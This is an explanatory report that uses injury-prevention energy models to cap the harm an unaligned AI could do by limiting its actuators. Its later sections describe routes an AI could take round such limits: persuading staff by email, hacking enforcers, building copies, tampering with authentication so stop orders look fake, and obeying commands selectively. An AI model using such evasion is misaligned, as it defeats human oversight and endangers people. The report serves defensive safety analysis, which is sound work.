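# Limiting actuators and energy release as a bound on the harm an unaligned AI can do

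## What does it mean to treat a hazard as energy?

Limiting actuators is a way to bound the harm an unaligned AI can do without first correcting its aims. An unaligned (or misaligned) AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An actuator is anything through which a system changes the world outside itself, such as a motor, a valve, a bank account or a login with permission to act. Much AI safety work tries to give systems better aims or to regulate the companies that build them. A designer who limits actuators instead treats the aims as unknown and possibly bad, and restricts the machines, money and computer systems the AI can operate.

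Treating a hazard as energy is a method from injury prevention, a branch of public health. Practitioners treat harm as energy that reaches people in amounts they cannot withstand, and prevent harm by controlling the energy and its release.

Applying the method to AI requires a few more terms. A store is a stock of energy, toxic or infectious material, money or authority that does harm when released or misused. A gate is a device, rule or person whose action or consent is needed before the release. In a waterworks, the chlorine tank is a store, and its gates are the valve, the valve's controller, and perhaps an operator who has to confirm the dose. A store is reachable if the AI can get at it directly or through a chain of steps in which each access gives the next. For example, a login to somebody's email may be enough to reset their bank account password. The upper limit on harm is the largest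 loss an AI could cause through everything it can reach, whatever its goals. If the only store an AI can reach is a prepaid card with $500 on it, it can cost the card's owner at most $500, however malicious or intelligent it is, but the limit must also include any harm that $500 can buy.

### From falls to energy

Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot in the First World War, survived a serious crash and wondered why other men had died in much milder ones. He suspected that many people could survive crashes, while nearly everyone else at the time thought that the way to prevent crash deaths was to prevent crashes. William Haddon, the physician who later gave injury prevention its main theory, told the story in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a paper from the late 1960s.

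In 1942 De Haven published an analysis of eight falls from heights of 50 to 150 feet. Without air resistance, such falls would end at roughly 60 to 110 km/h. He concluded that the body can briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across its long axis. Staying within that limit takes little cushioning, since someone who lands at 110 km/h and comes to rest evenly over 24 centimetres decelerates at about 200 g. A car interior that gives way by a hand's breadth or two can therefore determine whether the driver survives.

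James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell, stated the general principle in 1961. He wrote that a living body is injured "only by some energy interchange", and that the energy is mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon came to nearly the same view three months later. He had sat in on some of the conference for which Gibson wrote, but had neither heard nor read the paper, as he recalled in his 1980 review, *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*. Haddon added the less obvious cases of water, carbon monoxide and cyanide, which injure by interfering with the body's own exchange of energy, and frostbite, which comes from a lack of heat.

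In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon observed that injuries, like epidemics, have seasons and regional patterns, but he took a loose floorboard to be the equivalent of the germ. Haddon argued that the equivalent was energy, because people can break bones without a loose board but not without mechanical energy. A power line or a hot rivet carries energy as a mosquito carries malaria, and Haddon thought that many preventive measures had to work on the carriers.

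Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, restate the rule that the body is injured when energy reaches it in quantities or at rates it cannot withstand. Rate matters as much as quantity. The air force physician John Stapp, properly strapped in, slowed from 632 mph to a stop in 1.4 seconds, an average of about 20 g, without permanent injury. If he weighed 75 kg, his body lost about 3 million joules of kinetic energy.

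### Speed, energy and the pedestrian

A moving car is the standard illustration. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A 1,500 kg car carries about 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and about 579 kilojoules at 100 km/h. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy that the brakes, the bodywork or a person's body must absorb. Stapp's body lost about twenty times as much energy as the car has at 50 km/h, and he recovered because he lost it slowly and through a harness.

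A pedestrian hit by a car absorbs only part of the car's energy. The car hardly slows, and the person reaches roughly the car's speed, which gives a 75 kg adult about 7 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 50 km/h and 29 at 100 km/h. This energy also grows with the square of the speed.

Recent injury figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that Haddon once headed. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) uses 202 pedestrian crashes to estimate how the chance of injury rises with impact speed. According to *How tall vehicles and fast speeds increase pedestrian risks* (2024), the risk of serious injury between 15 and 35 mph rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height and from 11% to 91% for a pickup. Kinetic energy grows by a factor of 5.4 over the same range. The risk from the car grows by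 nearly the same factor, but risk cannot keep rising in proportion to energy, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The 202 crashes are also a small sample for estimating a whole curve.

IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) reports that a taller front end magnifies the effect of speed. When both vehicles are travelling at 35 mph, the pickup's extra weight adds little to the speed at which the pedestrian is thrown forward. Much depends on where the vehicle strikes the body. Energy indicates the scale of the danger here but leaves a good deal of the outcome undetermined, which is one of several ways it falls short as a measure of harm.

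### The ten strategies

Haddon turned the principle into a list of ten strategies, first in a short 1970 paper, *On the Escape of Tigers*, and then at length in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies* (1973). The early list is worded in terms of energy. In the version reprinted in the review *Haddon's countermeasures a better alternative to the hierarchy of hazard control*, the first strategy is to prevent "the initial marshalling of the form of energy". By 1980 Haddon had replaced "energy" with "hazard" throughout. The table below follows the 1980 order and takes its everyday examples from the same review. The last column extends the list to AI, replacing Haddon's hazard with the store.

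| | Strategy | Everyday example | Nearest counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent the creation of the hazard | Producing no thalidomide | Keeping no stock of a toxin at a plant that an AI runs |
| 2 | Reduce the amount of it | Lower vehicle speeds, less lead in paint | A small balance in the account; a robot arm too weak to break a bone |
| 3 | Prevent its release | Bolting or timbering a mine roof | A valve that opens only when a person turns a key |
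| 4 | Modify the rate or spread of release | Brakes, shutoff valves | A daily ceiling on transfers |
| 5 | Separate hazard and people in time or space | Walkways over or around a hazard | Running the robot only while the hall is empty |
| 6 | Put a material barrier between them | Surgeon's gloves | A cage around the robot; a computer with no network connection |
| 7 | Modify the hazard's basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away on impact | A login that can read records but cannot change them |
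| 8 | Make what needs protection more resistant | Immunization | Repairing security flaws in the systems within the AI's reach |
| 9 | Begin to counter the damage | Extricating trapped miners | Cancelling the login, freezing the account, cutting the power |
| 10 | Stabilize, repair and rehabilitate | Rebuilding after a fire | Restoring files from backups, compensating the victims |

The entries differ in how they affect the upper limit on harm. Emptying or shrinking the store lowers the limit even if the AI defeats every other safeguard, because little is left to release. Locks, cages and network barriers lower it only while they hold. A limit on the rate of release gives people time to respond, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices. An account limited to losing $1,000 a day can lose $7,000 if its owner checks it weekly. The read-only login is harder to classify because it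 stops the AI from altering records but still lets it learn from them.

Haddon thought that his ten strategies covered every measure anyone could take against any environmental hazard. In the 1973 paper he extended the scheme to pollutants, drugs and microorganisms, and his four worked cases were hip fractures among the elderly, burns, drowning, and a mob damaging the White House or some other building. By 1980 his list of hazards included weapons, oil spills and "even whalers and regimes that may, or do, wage war". A list so general is bound to fit AI as well, so the fit is no evidence that the measures work. Haddon himself said that the scheme helps people find and compare options but gives no formula for choosing among them.

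A mob is the hazard most like an unaligned AI, because a crowd has purposes. A fence stops a crowd whatever its grievance, but people who find the front gate locked may walk round to the back. Floodwater will also flow round to the back, though it doesn't search for a route. In this report, substitution means switching to another way of doing the same thing after someone has blocked the first.

Haddon's scheme is attractive for AI because it focuses on ways to reduce damage, and these often work when nobody knows the cause, as he notes near the end of his review. Pasteurization makes milk safe even if no one has identified the germs in it. Guards and insulation prevent injuries regardless of why people come into contact with machines and wires. Nobody can yet confidently determine an AI system's aims from its inner workings, so a protection that does not depend on knowing them would be very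 valuable.

### Before, during and after

Haddon also divided every injury into three phases. In a road crash, the first phase covers what makes the crash more likely, such as alcohol, a worn tyre or a badly designed road. In the second, the design of the vehicle and the roadside determines what the crash does to the people in it. In the third, the outcome depends on rescue and treatment. He crossed the phases with three factors (the person, the vehicle and the surroundings) to make a grid, now called the Haddon matrix, which planners can use to look for combinations they have neglected. In 1980 he illustrated the phases with an industrial machine. A shield over the moving parts belongs to the first phase, an automatic shutoff when a worker's hand is caught to the second, and an emergency release for a hand still trapped in the stopped machine to the third.

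The middle phase was the contentious one. Some people argued that crashes were too rare to design for. Haddon answered with an estimate, made with James Goddard, that at least one car in five would in its lifetime be in a crash where someone was injured by hitting the interior. For seventy years, carmakers had built steering shafts "like a spear aimed at the driver's chest". Preliminary research suggested that the energy-absorbing steering columns introduced in 1966 were cutting injuries and deaths among drivers by 70 to 80 per cent.

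For an AI system, training and testing happen mostly before the event. Limits on actuators matter mostly during the event, when the system is already attempting something nobody intended. Shutting it down and repairing the damage come afterward. Limiting actuators is no reason to stop working on the system's aims, just as Haddon did not ask anyone to give up on preventing crashes.

### Why passive measures came first

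Haddon ranked protective measures by how much effort they require from the people they protect. A passive measure, such as a purified water supply, works without anyone having to cooperate each time, while an active measure, such as boiling one's own water, takes effort on every occasion. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) preferred passive measures wherever feasible, based largely on evidence from seat belts.

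In a well-designed trial, persuasion failed to increase seat belt use. Researchers in a town with two separate television cables showed viewers on one cable professionally made messages in favour of belts, a campaign that would have cost about seven million dollars nationwide. Reminders did little better. Carmakers added a buzzer and a light to 1972 models, but most people found ways round them. The 1974 models had a starter lock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had gone through a sequence that included handling the belts. Early results showed about half of drivers wearing belts in cars with the lock, compared with a quarter in cars without it.

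A device that immobilized the car doubled belt use but still left almost half of the drivers unbelted. Baker and Haddon preferred the airbag, which inflates in a sufficiently severe crash whether or not the driver has thought about it. They also pointed out that airbags and good guardrails save lives in crashes caused by drunk, inexperienced or even suicidal drivers. The suicidal driver is relevant to AI because the protection works against the driver's intention. However, an AI could study a safeguard at length to find a way around it, which the driver has not done with the airbag.

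Runyan and Baker note that most of the ten strategies lend themselves to passive measures. Two safeguards on an AI system can look alike on paper even though one is active and the other passive. If an employee has to approve each payment that an AI proposes, the protection is active because it lasts only as long as the employee keeps reading the requests. Just as people disabled seat-belt buzzers, they will learn to click "approve" without reading. A spending limit that the bank's own system enforces on the account is passive, though somebody must still set it and refrain from raising it when it gets in the way.

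### From cars to software

Engineers applied the energy view to computing before anyone applied it to AI. Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of engineered systems, addressed misconceptions about software in a 2020 column for *Communications of the ACM*, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* Leveson argues that software emits signals and that the harm comes from what those signals control. A program that computes a wrong radiation dose hurts nobody while it runs on a disconnected laptop, but the same error can kill once the program controls a radiation machine. Leveson's remedy is new engineering of both the software and the system around it, which goes well beyond putting physical limits on the machine.

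An AI system, like any other program, can do physical damage only through something that holds energy or dangerous material, and there is usually a gate between the two. Money and authority fit the analogy less well because they aren't forms of energy, but they too are held in stores that someone can make smaller or put behind a gate.

*Controlling AGI Risk*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed something close to this. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.) The post defines a sensor as a mechanism through which an agent acquires data, an actuator as one through which it acts, and a constraint as anything that limits the agent's interaction with an object. It argues that society already controls risk through many laws, penalties, customs and physical barriers, but that nearly all of them are built around human beings, and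 jail and fines look like unreliable deterrents to an AI. Every agent, however, depends on sensors, actuators and the signal paths between them, and people can constrain it at any of those points. For example, someone could drop an office chair from a roof onto a passer-by. Good manners discourage people from doing this, but bolting the chair to the floor prevents it. The post concludes that people should consider every part of society's technical and social systems as a place to control AI.

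Readers were sympathetic but unconvinced. One wrote that the post boils down to "Someone will have to do something", and asked what. The same reader complained that its definitions and axioms imitate a mathematical proof, but the steps don't follow from one another. The criticism is fair, since the post doesn't specify a constraint on any particular AI system or estimate what one would achieve. The author promised more examples in a follow-up.

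Another commenter pointed out that the post, by dividing AI safety into value alignment and governance, leaves out existing work on control. That work tries to keep an AI's operators in charge even if the system turns out to be unaligned, by isolating it, testing it and keeping the means to shut it off. The commenter also doubted that "objects" is a wide enough category. An AI could assemble scattered technical information into a recipe for a weapon without moving anything, and securing physical objects would not prevent that. A capable enough AI might also build its own machines and supply chains, outside every system that people had thought to constrain.

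The injury researchers based their case on numbers, but neither the post nor the replies contain any. The claim to test is that people can cap the harm an AI can do at a level they choose, whatever its aims, by restricting the energy stores it can reach and the gates it can open. The main objection is that an AI able to influence people can get them to do what it cannot do itself, by paying, persuading, deceiving or advising them, and so act through actuators that nobody gave it.

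## How is an upper limit on harm worked out?

Before operators can lower the limit on the harm their AI can do, they have to work out what that limit is. They need an inventory of what the AI could reach and a diagram of how it could reach it, but they don't need to know the AI's aims. The work has four steps.

1. List the stores, including those that look out of the AI's reach.
2. Give each store a maximum loss, L. This is the most that its release or misuse could cost, in money, lives or both, if somebody were trying to do damage with it.
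3. List the gates: the valves, passwords, rules and people that stand in front of each store.
4. Draw an arrow from each access to whatever it opens. A login that can reset a password gets an arrow to the account behind that password.

The operators then start from the accesses they gave the AI and mark everything those accesses open. They mark whatever the newly marked items open in turn, and carry on until a round adds nothing. The marked stores make up the reachable set, R. If H is the total harm the AI does and L(s) is the maximum loss for store s, then

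H ≤ Σ L(s), summed over every store s in R

Every loss comes from the release or misuse of some store. The AI can release or misuse only the stores it can reach, and each can cause a loss of at most its L, so the total loss cannot exceed the sum of those L values. This limit holds whatever the AI's aims are, because the sum already assumes that it releases or misuses every store it can reach and causes the greatest possible loss with each. The limit also holds however intelligent the AI is, as long as the list and the drawing are complete.

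The estimate of L for one store has to assume that the AI is using everything else it can reach at the same time, because two accesses that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. L also has to include refills. If the firm tops up an account every month, L for that account includes every top-up the AI could spend before somebody checks the statements.

### A warehouse with three actuators

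Take a cold store for frozen food, on an isolated site where up to 40 people work. An AI runs the packing line through a robot arm, a purchasing account and email. (The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The arm stacks crates inside a fenced cell. The arm and the crates it can touch are worth $80,000, and a turnstile admits one technician at a time, so the arm could destroy $80,000 of property and kill one person. If the cell had only a notice on the fence to keep a second person out, the AI could email five technicians to come at once, and L for the arm would rise to five lives.

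The purchasing account holds $20,000, has no overdraft and can pay only three suppliers of cardboard and tape. The email account lets the AI write to the firm's staff. An email contains no money and almost no energy, so its own L is zero.

In this first drawing, the AI can do at most $100,000 of damage and kill at most one person. Removing the arm lowers the limit to $20,000 and no deaths. Removing the account instead lowers it to $80,000 and still one death, while removing only email doesn't change it.

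However, the people who read the emails have their own access. The finance manager can pay bills from the firm's main account, which holds $2 million. The refrigeration engineer can open the valves of the cooling plant, which runs on ammonia, a toxic gas. A full release could kill all 40 people on the site and ruin $5 million of food. If these two would act on a convincing email, they are gates that the AI can open, and each needs an arrow from the email account.

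| Actuators the AI has | Limit if nobody acts on its emails | Limit if the two recipients do |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, account and email | $100,000 and 1 life | $7.1 million and 41 lives |
| Account and email | $20,000 | $7.02 million and 40 lives |
| Arm and email | $80,000 and 1 life | $7.08 million and 41 lives |
| Email only | Nothing | $7 million and 40 lives |
| Arm and account | $100,000 and 1 life | $100,000 and 1 life |

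Email raises the financial limit 71-fold, while the arm adds only $80,000 and one life to the harm possible through email, even though the arm looks more dangerous. The total of 41 lives is one more than the number of people on the site because the sum includes the technician in the cell twice, which is acceptable in an upper limit because it only makes the total too high.

Even $7.1 million may be too low, because the main account can pay anyone and staff can forward an email to people outside the firm. The drawing ought to continue to whatever $2 million can buy. If the operators draw an arrow to everything any reader could conceivably do, the limit becomes too high to be useful, but it is false if they omit something readers would in fact do. The right drawing depends on how readily people do what an AI asks, which the operators can't determine by drawing.

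### When an arrow is missing

An unnecessary arrow makes the limit too high, which may make extra work for the firm, but a single missing arrow can make it too low. Suppose an ammonia pipe crosses the ceiling of the robot's cell, where the arm can break it, and nobody put the pipe in the drawing. Even with email switched off, the AI can then do $5.1 million of damage and kill everyone on the site, while the firm believes the limit is $100,000 and one life.

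This is where the AI's intelligence comes back in. It made no difference to the proof, but a more capable system will find more of the routes that its operators overlooked. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out the general argument that restrictions on a powerful enough agent fail by default. They list four ways round a restriction:

- The agent acts through others, such as people it can direct in detail, or governments and companies.
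- It uses tools, or builds copies and successors to which the restriction does not apply.
- It hacks or dismantles whatever enforces the restriction, which is itself a physical thing in the same world.
- It does something that nobody foresaw.

Careful operators can draw the first three by treating people as gates, treating any computer that could run a copy of the AI as a store, and adding arrows that point at the gates to show who or what could alter them. In the warehouse, the software that limits the arm's speed needs such an arrow if the AI's login can change the software's settings. They cannot draw the fourth way in advance. Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization and take no position on whether such agents are realistic, so for weaker systems their list works better as a checklist than as a refutation.

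They also ask what a model must contain to be usable for evaluating the argument. A model used to examine the first route needs other agents that react flexibly to what the AI does. The computer game *The Sims* is unsuitable because its simulated people are too inflexible. The first drawing of the warehouse is unsuitable for much the same reason, because it assumes that the staff never read their email.

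Deleting arrows calls for similar caution. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that one pathway, but that the overall risk can't be assessed without examining the alternatives. If the firm takes the valve key away from the refrigeration engineer, the limit doesn't change as long as the shift supervisor has another key and reads the AI's emails.

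### Small signals, large releases

A blow from the arm might carry a few hundred joules, but the ammonia it releases could kill everyone in the building. Engineers call it amplification when a small input controls a large output, and most useful machines depend on it. A road tanker is an extreme case. Petrol contains roughly 33 million joules per litre, so a tanker with 30,000 litres carries about a trillion joules, the kinetic energy of nearly seven million 1,500 kg cars travelling at 50 km/h. An electrical pulse of a tenth of a joule can switch the relay that opens the discharge valve. If the spill then ignites, the fire can release about ten trillion times the energy of the pulse.

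A limit on what the AI emits therefore gives no protection. Operators could restrict its computer to a few watts and its messages to a few characters, and the AI could still open the valve. As Leveson points out, harm comes from what software signals control rather than from the signals themselves, so the limit has to apply to what the AI can trigger. This means L belongs to the tanker, and an arrow runs to the tanker from anything that can work the relay.

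Amplification can also help the people setting the limit. If the relay is the only way to open the valve, a cheap manual switch in the relay's wire is enough to block the release of the whole terajoule.

### Is the joule a good measure?

Injury researchers measured many hazards in joules, and using a single physical unit for L would make losses easy to add up. Joules work tolerably well for petrol, since a tanker with half the fuel can feed about half the fire. They are misleading elsewhere because they don't measure how fast energy is released. A 100-gram bar of chocolate contains about 2 million joules, more than the explosive in a typical hand grenade, but the body takes hours to release them.

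Harm from pathogens is harder to limit by energy, because the host supplies nearly all the energy for their growth. A single bacterium contains a few billionths of a joule, but if it divides every half hour inside a host, it has about a billion descendants after 15 hours. Haddon's strategy of reducing the amount of a hazard also does little here unless the amount goes to zero. Halving the petrol in a tank halves the possible fire, but half a vial of a contagious virus can start the same epidemic as a full one.

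Losing money or data can harm people without any release of energy. A bank's computers use about as much electricity to transfer $20 as to transfer $2 million. If an AI deletes a hospital's patient records, patients may die because a doctor cannot look up an allergy.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson wrote that the most common accident models assume accidents come from an uncontrolled release of energy or from interference with its normal flow. As people depend more on information systems, missing or incorrect information can also lead to unacceptable physical, scientific or financial losses. The joule therefore can't serve as a common unit for L. Lives and money are cruder units, but they measure the loss itself. Leveson's criticism doesn't refute Haddon, who had already replaced "energy" with "hazard" in his own list by 1980.

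An early attempt to rate AI systems by energy had the same problem. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) proposed a set of tags for describing an AI together with the system around it. One tag is energy level, which is low for battery-powered devices, household appliances and computers, medium for transport and small factories, and high for nuclear power and space travel. To grade potential damage, they combine the energy level with a "knowledge gap", which compares how well people understand a technology with how widely they use it.

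They tried the tags on HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its control of the life-support system rated low on both energy and knowledge gap, which gave it the lowest damage grade on the scale. Their separate estimate of the maximum damage, in the same row of the table, is four lives and $10 billion. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, also rated low on energy because it produced only text. Users manipulated it into producing hate speech, and Microsoft took it offline.

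### Putting a figure on the worst case

The maximum-damage tag is the closest existing counterpart to L. For each thing an AI controls, Williams and Yampolskiy ask how much damage somebody could do by using it maliciously, and treat the answer as an upper limit. They expect real accidents to do far less damage, because few AI failures are malicious. They reviewed 92 incidents from a public database and found that eight involved some degree of malicious intent. The AI itself could be seen as the malicious party in only two of those eight.

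They estimate the limit by imagining a human adversary who takes over the AI component and tries to do as much harm as possible. They chose a human because the true worst case would be extraordinarily unlikely or would need a superhuman AI. Using a human adversary makes the estimate feasible and is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but the result is not an upper limit for an AI that is better than people at finding ways to do damage.

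They admit that the figure is very hard to predict, and give the cooling system of a nuclear plant as an example. One analyst might put the maximum damage at a lost day of production, because a backup system would take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too, and count the loss of the reactor core. A third might notice that the containment building could also fail, in which case a meltdown could harm millions of people. The estimates differ because the analysts make different assumptions about which safeguards will hold. To be a true upper limit, L has to be calculated as if every safeguard the AI can disable will fail.

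An estimated upper limit on harm can be too low even for a simple machine. Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at about $200, for toppled furniture or a fall down the stairs. In a footnote, they report that a similar machine got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who was in pain and needed paramedics to get free. This was more harm than they had thought possible, because they had not considered that a person might be lying within the machine's reach.

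The scheme has another gap as a way of finding an upper limit: it rates the damage for each target separately, with the AI component in isolation, and never adds up the damage across targets or follows the access that one target gives to the next. Its users get a list of values of L without the drawing. Unlike the bare formula, the scheme does include tags for whether people could step in. These record how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often somebody looks, and how easily that person could put things right. Operators need this information to estimate L for a store that refills or drains slowly, because the loss depends on how long the AI can carry on.

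### Control in place of energy

Leveson's alternative to energy models is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. Its basic concept is the constraint, a condition that a system must always meet, for example that the power is off whenever the access door is open. Accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces the constraints. Controllers, which may be programs, people or whole organizations, enforce them. Each controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and feedback about its current state. Controllers form a hierarchy, from legislatures and regulators through company managers to the software that moves a valve.

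Leveson illustrates the approach with an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at the low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the air. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, but the design lacked a constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst goes in.

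An inventory of stores would have given a correct upper limit for this accident. The computer worked the valves, so the reactor's contents were reachable, and L would have covered their complete release by any sequence of events. The inventory would not have prevented the release, but STAMP might have, because an engineer who looks for missing constraints has a chance of finding this one. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures. That definition helps an engineer improve a plant, but it gives no maximum loss for an AI that is trying to defeat the controls.

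STAMP is more useful for deciding where to draw the arrows, because it counts people as parts of the control loop. Leveson argues that software that only advises a human operator can still be safety-critical, contrary to a common argument, because it controls the process indirectly and its errors can cause accidents. One example is TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. Leveson describes the pilot as its primary actuator, "who may or may not respond". The finance manager and the refrigeration engineer are likewise actuators for the warehouse AI, since they may or may not act on its emails.

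*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to people losing control of an AI. It uses the model's companion technique for analysing hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, in which a controller fails to act, acts needlessly, acts at the wrong time, or acts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about.

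Barrett and colleagues study a simple case in which a human controller supervises a system containing an AI. The actuators in their analysis belong to the human, who can change the AI's instructions, add safeguards to its interface or shut it down. They find several ways this control can fail that apply directly to gates. An AI with its own aims may obey commands only when they don't interfere with those aims. It may act too fast for the human to respond. It may tamper with the authentication system so that a genuine order to stop appears to come from an impostor. Or the human may see that the AI should be shut down but refuse because the organization has come to depend on it.

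They know of no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, that can guarantee to find every hazard. It remains open whether their method can be applied to AGI, and they leave out systems with several interacting AIs and people who deliberately undermine control. A diagram of access can't be guaranteed complete either, although a systematic search should find more of the missing arrows than a casual look round the building.

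### Measuring reach in bits

Information theory offers a way to measure actuators without deciding in advance what counts as harm. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. In symbols, for an agent that starts in state s and takes actions A that lead to a later state S′,

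empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits an observer of the outcome learns about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, an agent whose actions change nothing has zero bits, and one that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N. If the warehouse arm can put a crate into any of eight bins and see where it lands, it has three bits.

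Like the upper limit on harm, empowerment contains no goal and concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the measure applies to any kind of agent in any surroundings. They repeat Klyubin's examples of money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), empowerment is at most the number of steps multiplied by log₂ of the number of actions possible at each step. An AI that can set a valve to open or shut once an hour therefore has at most 24 bits of empowerment over a day.

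In the warehouse, this ceiling is about 16 bits for one order from the purchasing account. The order must be for a whole number of dollars and go to one of three suppliers, which allows about 60,000 choices. For one email of a thousand letters and spaces, the ceiling is about 4,750 bits. Email is the weakest of the three actuators in joules but by far the strongest in bits, which agrees with the limits in the table.

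Empowerment is a poor measure of harm, though, because it gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight. The valve on a petrol tanker and the switch on a desk lamp each count as one bit. Salge and colleagues also point out that empowerment counts only the influence that an agent can sense. If the arm injures somebody out of view of its cameras, the injury adds nothing to the AI's empowerment. Removing the cameras would lower the AI's empowerment but leave the danger unchanged or make it worse.

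*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the idea to AI agents that work through text. The researchers define empowerment over the true state of the surroundings, which in principle deals with the problem of unseen effects, and estimate it from records of what agents observed and did. In one test, a language model moved around a grid of 25 squares. When immovable boxes confined it to two squares, its empowerment was very low. An open route between the boxes raised the score, and boxes that the agent could push raised it further. Where the researchers could calculate the true values, the rank correlation with their estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94.

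The grid confirms on a small scale that physical obstacles reduce what an agent can bring about. But Song and colleagues measure the influence an agent exerts during its normal behavior, instead of the maximum used in the original definition. A capable AI that was waiting for a better time to act would get a low score. Song and colleagues also found that the score rises with average success at tasks, and propose it as a measure of general capability. The score doesn't set an upper limit on harm, but it could help an operator notice that a new model gets more out of the same actuators than the old one did.

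### Limits as claims in a safety case

Some developers and regulators have begun to write limits on actuators into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims used in safety cases. One group concerns what the system cannot do. An "actuation-limited" claim might be that "System X cannot issue direct actuation commands to industrial equipment." An access-limited claim might be that the system cannot connect to outside databases or the internet, and a tool-use-limited claim might be that it can run only tools on an approved list.

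Lee and colleagues distinguish these control-based claims, which depend on how engineers have built and connected the system, from intrinsic claims, which depend on the model itself. A claim that the system will refuse certain requests is intrinsic if the model has learned to refuse them, and control-based if a filter outside the model does the refusing. Only control-based claims can support an upper limit on harm, because intrinsic claims rely on the good behaviour that is in doubt when an AI may be unaligned. To back up claims about what a system cannot do, the developer has to let people inspect the mechanism or try to break it.

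In the example, the warehouse's owner could truthfully claim that the AI cannot issue direct commands to the ammonia plant, and an inspector could trace every cable and agree. But the AI could still write to the engineer, so this claim would not bound the harm. To do that, a claim would have to cover every chain of access that ends at the ammonia, including those that pass through people, and it would hold only for the connections that existed on the day of the inspection. Lee and colleagues list expanded tool access among the changes that invalidate old evidence, but at most about a tenth of the studies they reviewed tied the safety claims to monitoring of the system in use.

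## How well can machines and dangerous materials be limited?

A limit on an energy store can be physical, software or procedural. A motor too weak to break a finger is a physical limit, because no command can make it stronger. A speed ceiling in the motor's controller is a software limit, which holds until somebody changes the code. Requiring a technician to approve each movement is a procedural limit, which depends on the technician. Robots have mostly software limits, while the largest energy stores depend heavily on procedure.

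| Store | Who holds the gate | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of a robot arm | The firm that installs the robot | Mostly software; physical where the motors are weak |
| Heat, pressure and chemicals in a plant | The plant's operator | Physical interlocks, backed by software and procedure |
| Nuclear weapons | National leaders and launch crews | Physical locks and procedure |
| Strong greenhouse gases | Manufacturers and their regulators | Procedural |
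| Synthetic DNA | The companies that make it | Software and procedural, often voluntary |

### How fast may a robot move near people?

Collaborative robots share a workspace with people instead of running inside a cage. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on how hard these robots may hit someone, in ISO/TS 15066. The limits, part of a method called power and force limiting, are based on when people feel pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force at which each began to hurt. Pain begins before injury, so a robot that stays below these forces should not injure anyone. ISO doubles the permitted force for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull and face. It acknowledges that the values come from limited data and may change.

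The steps from a force to a speed are set out by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. A robot with effective mass m_R, moving at speed v, hits a body part with effective mass m_H that is at rest. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). At that moment the tissue is under the greatest load, and the energy stored in it is

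E = ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit:

E = F²/2k = ½μv², so v = F/√(μk)

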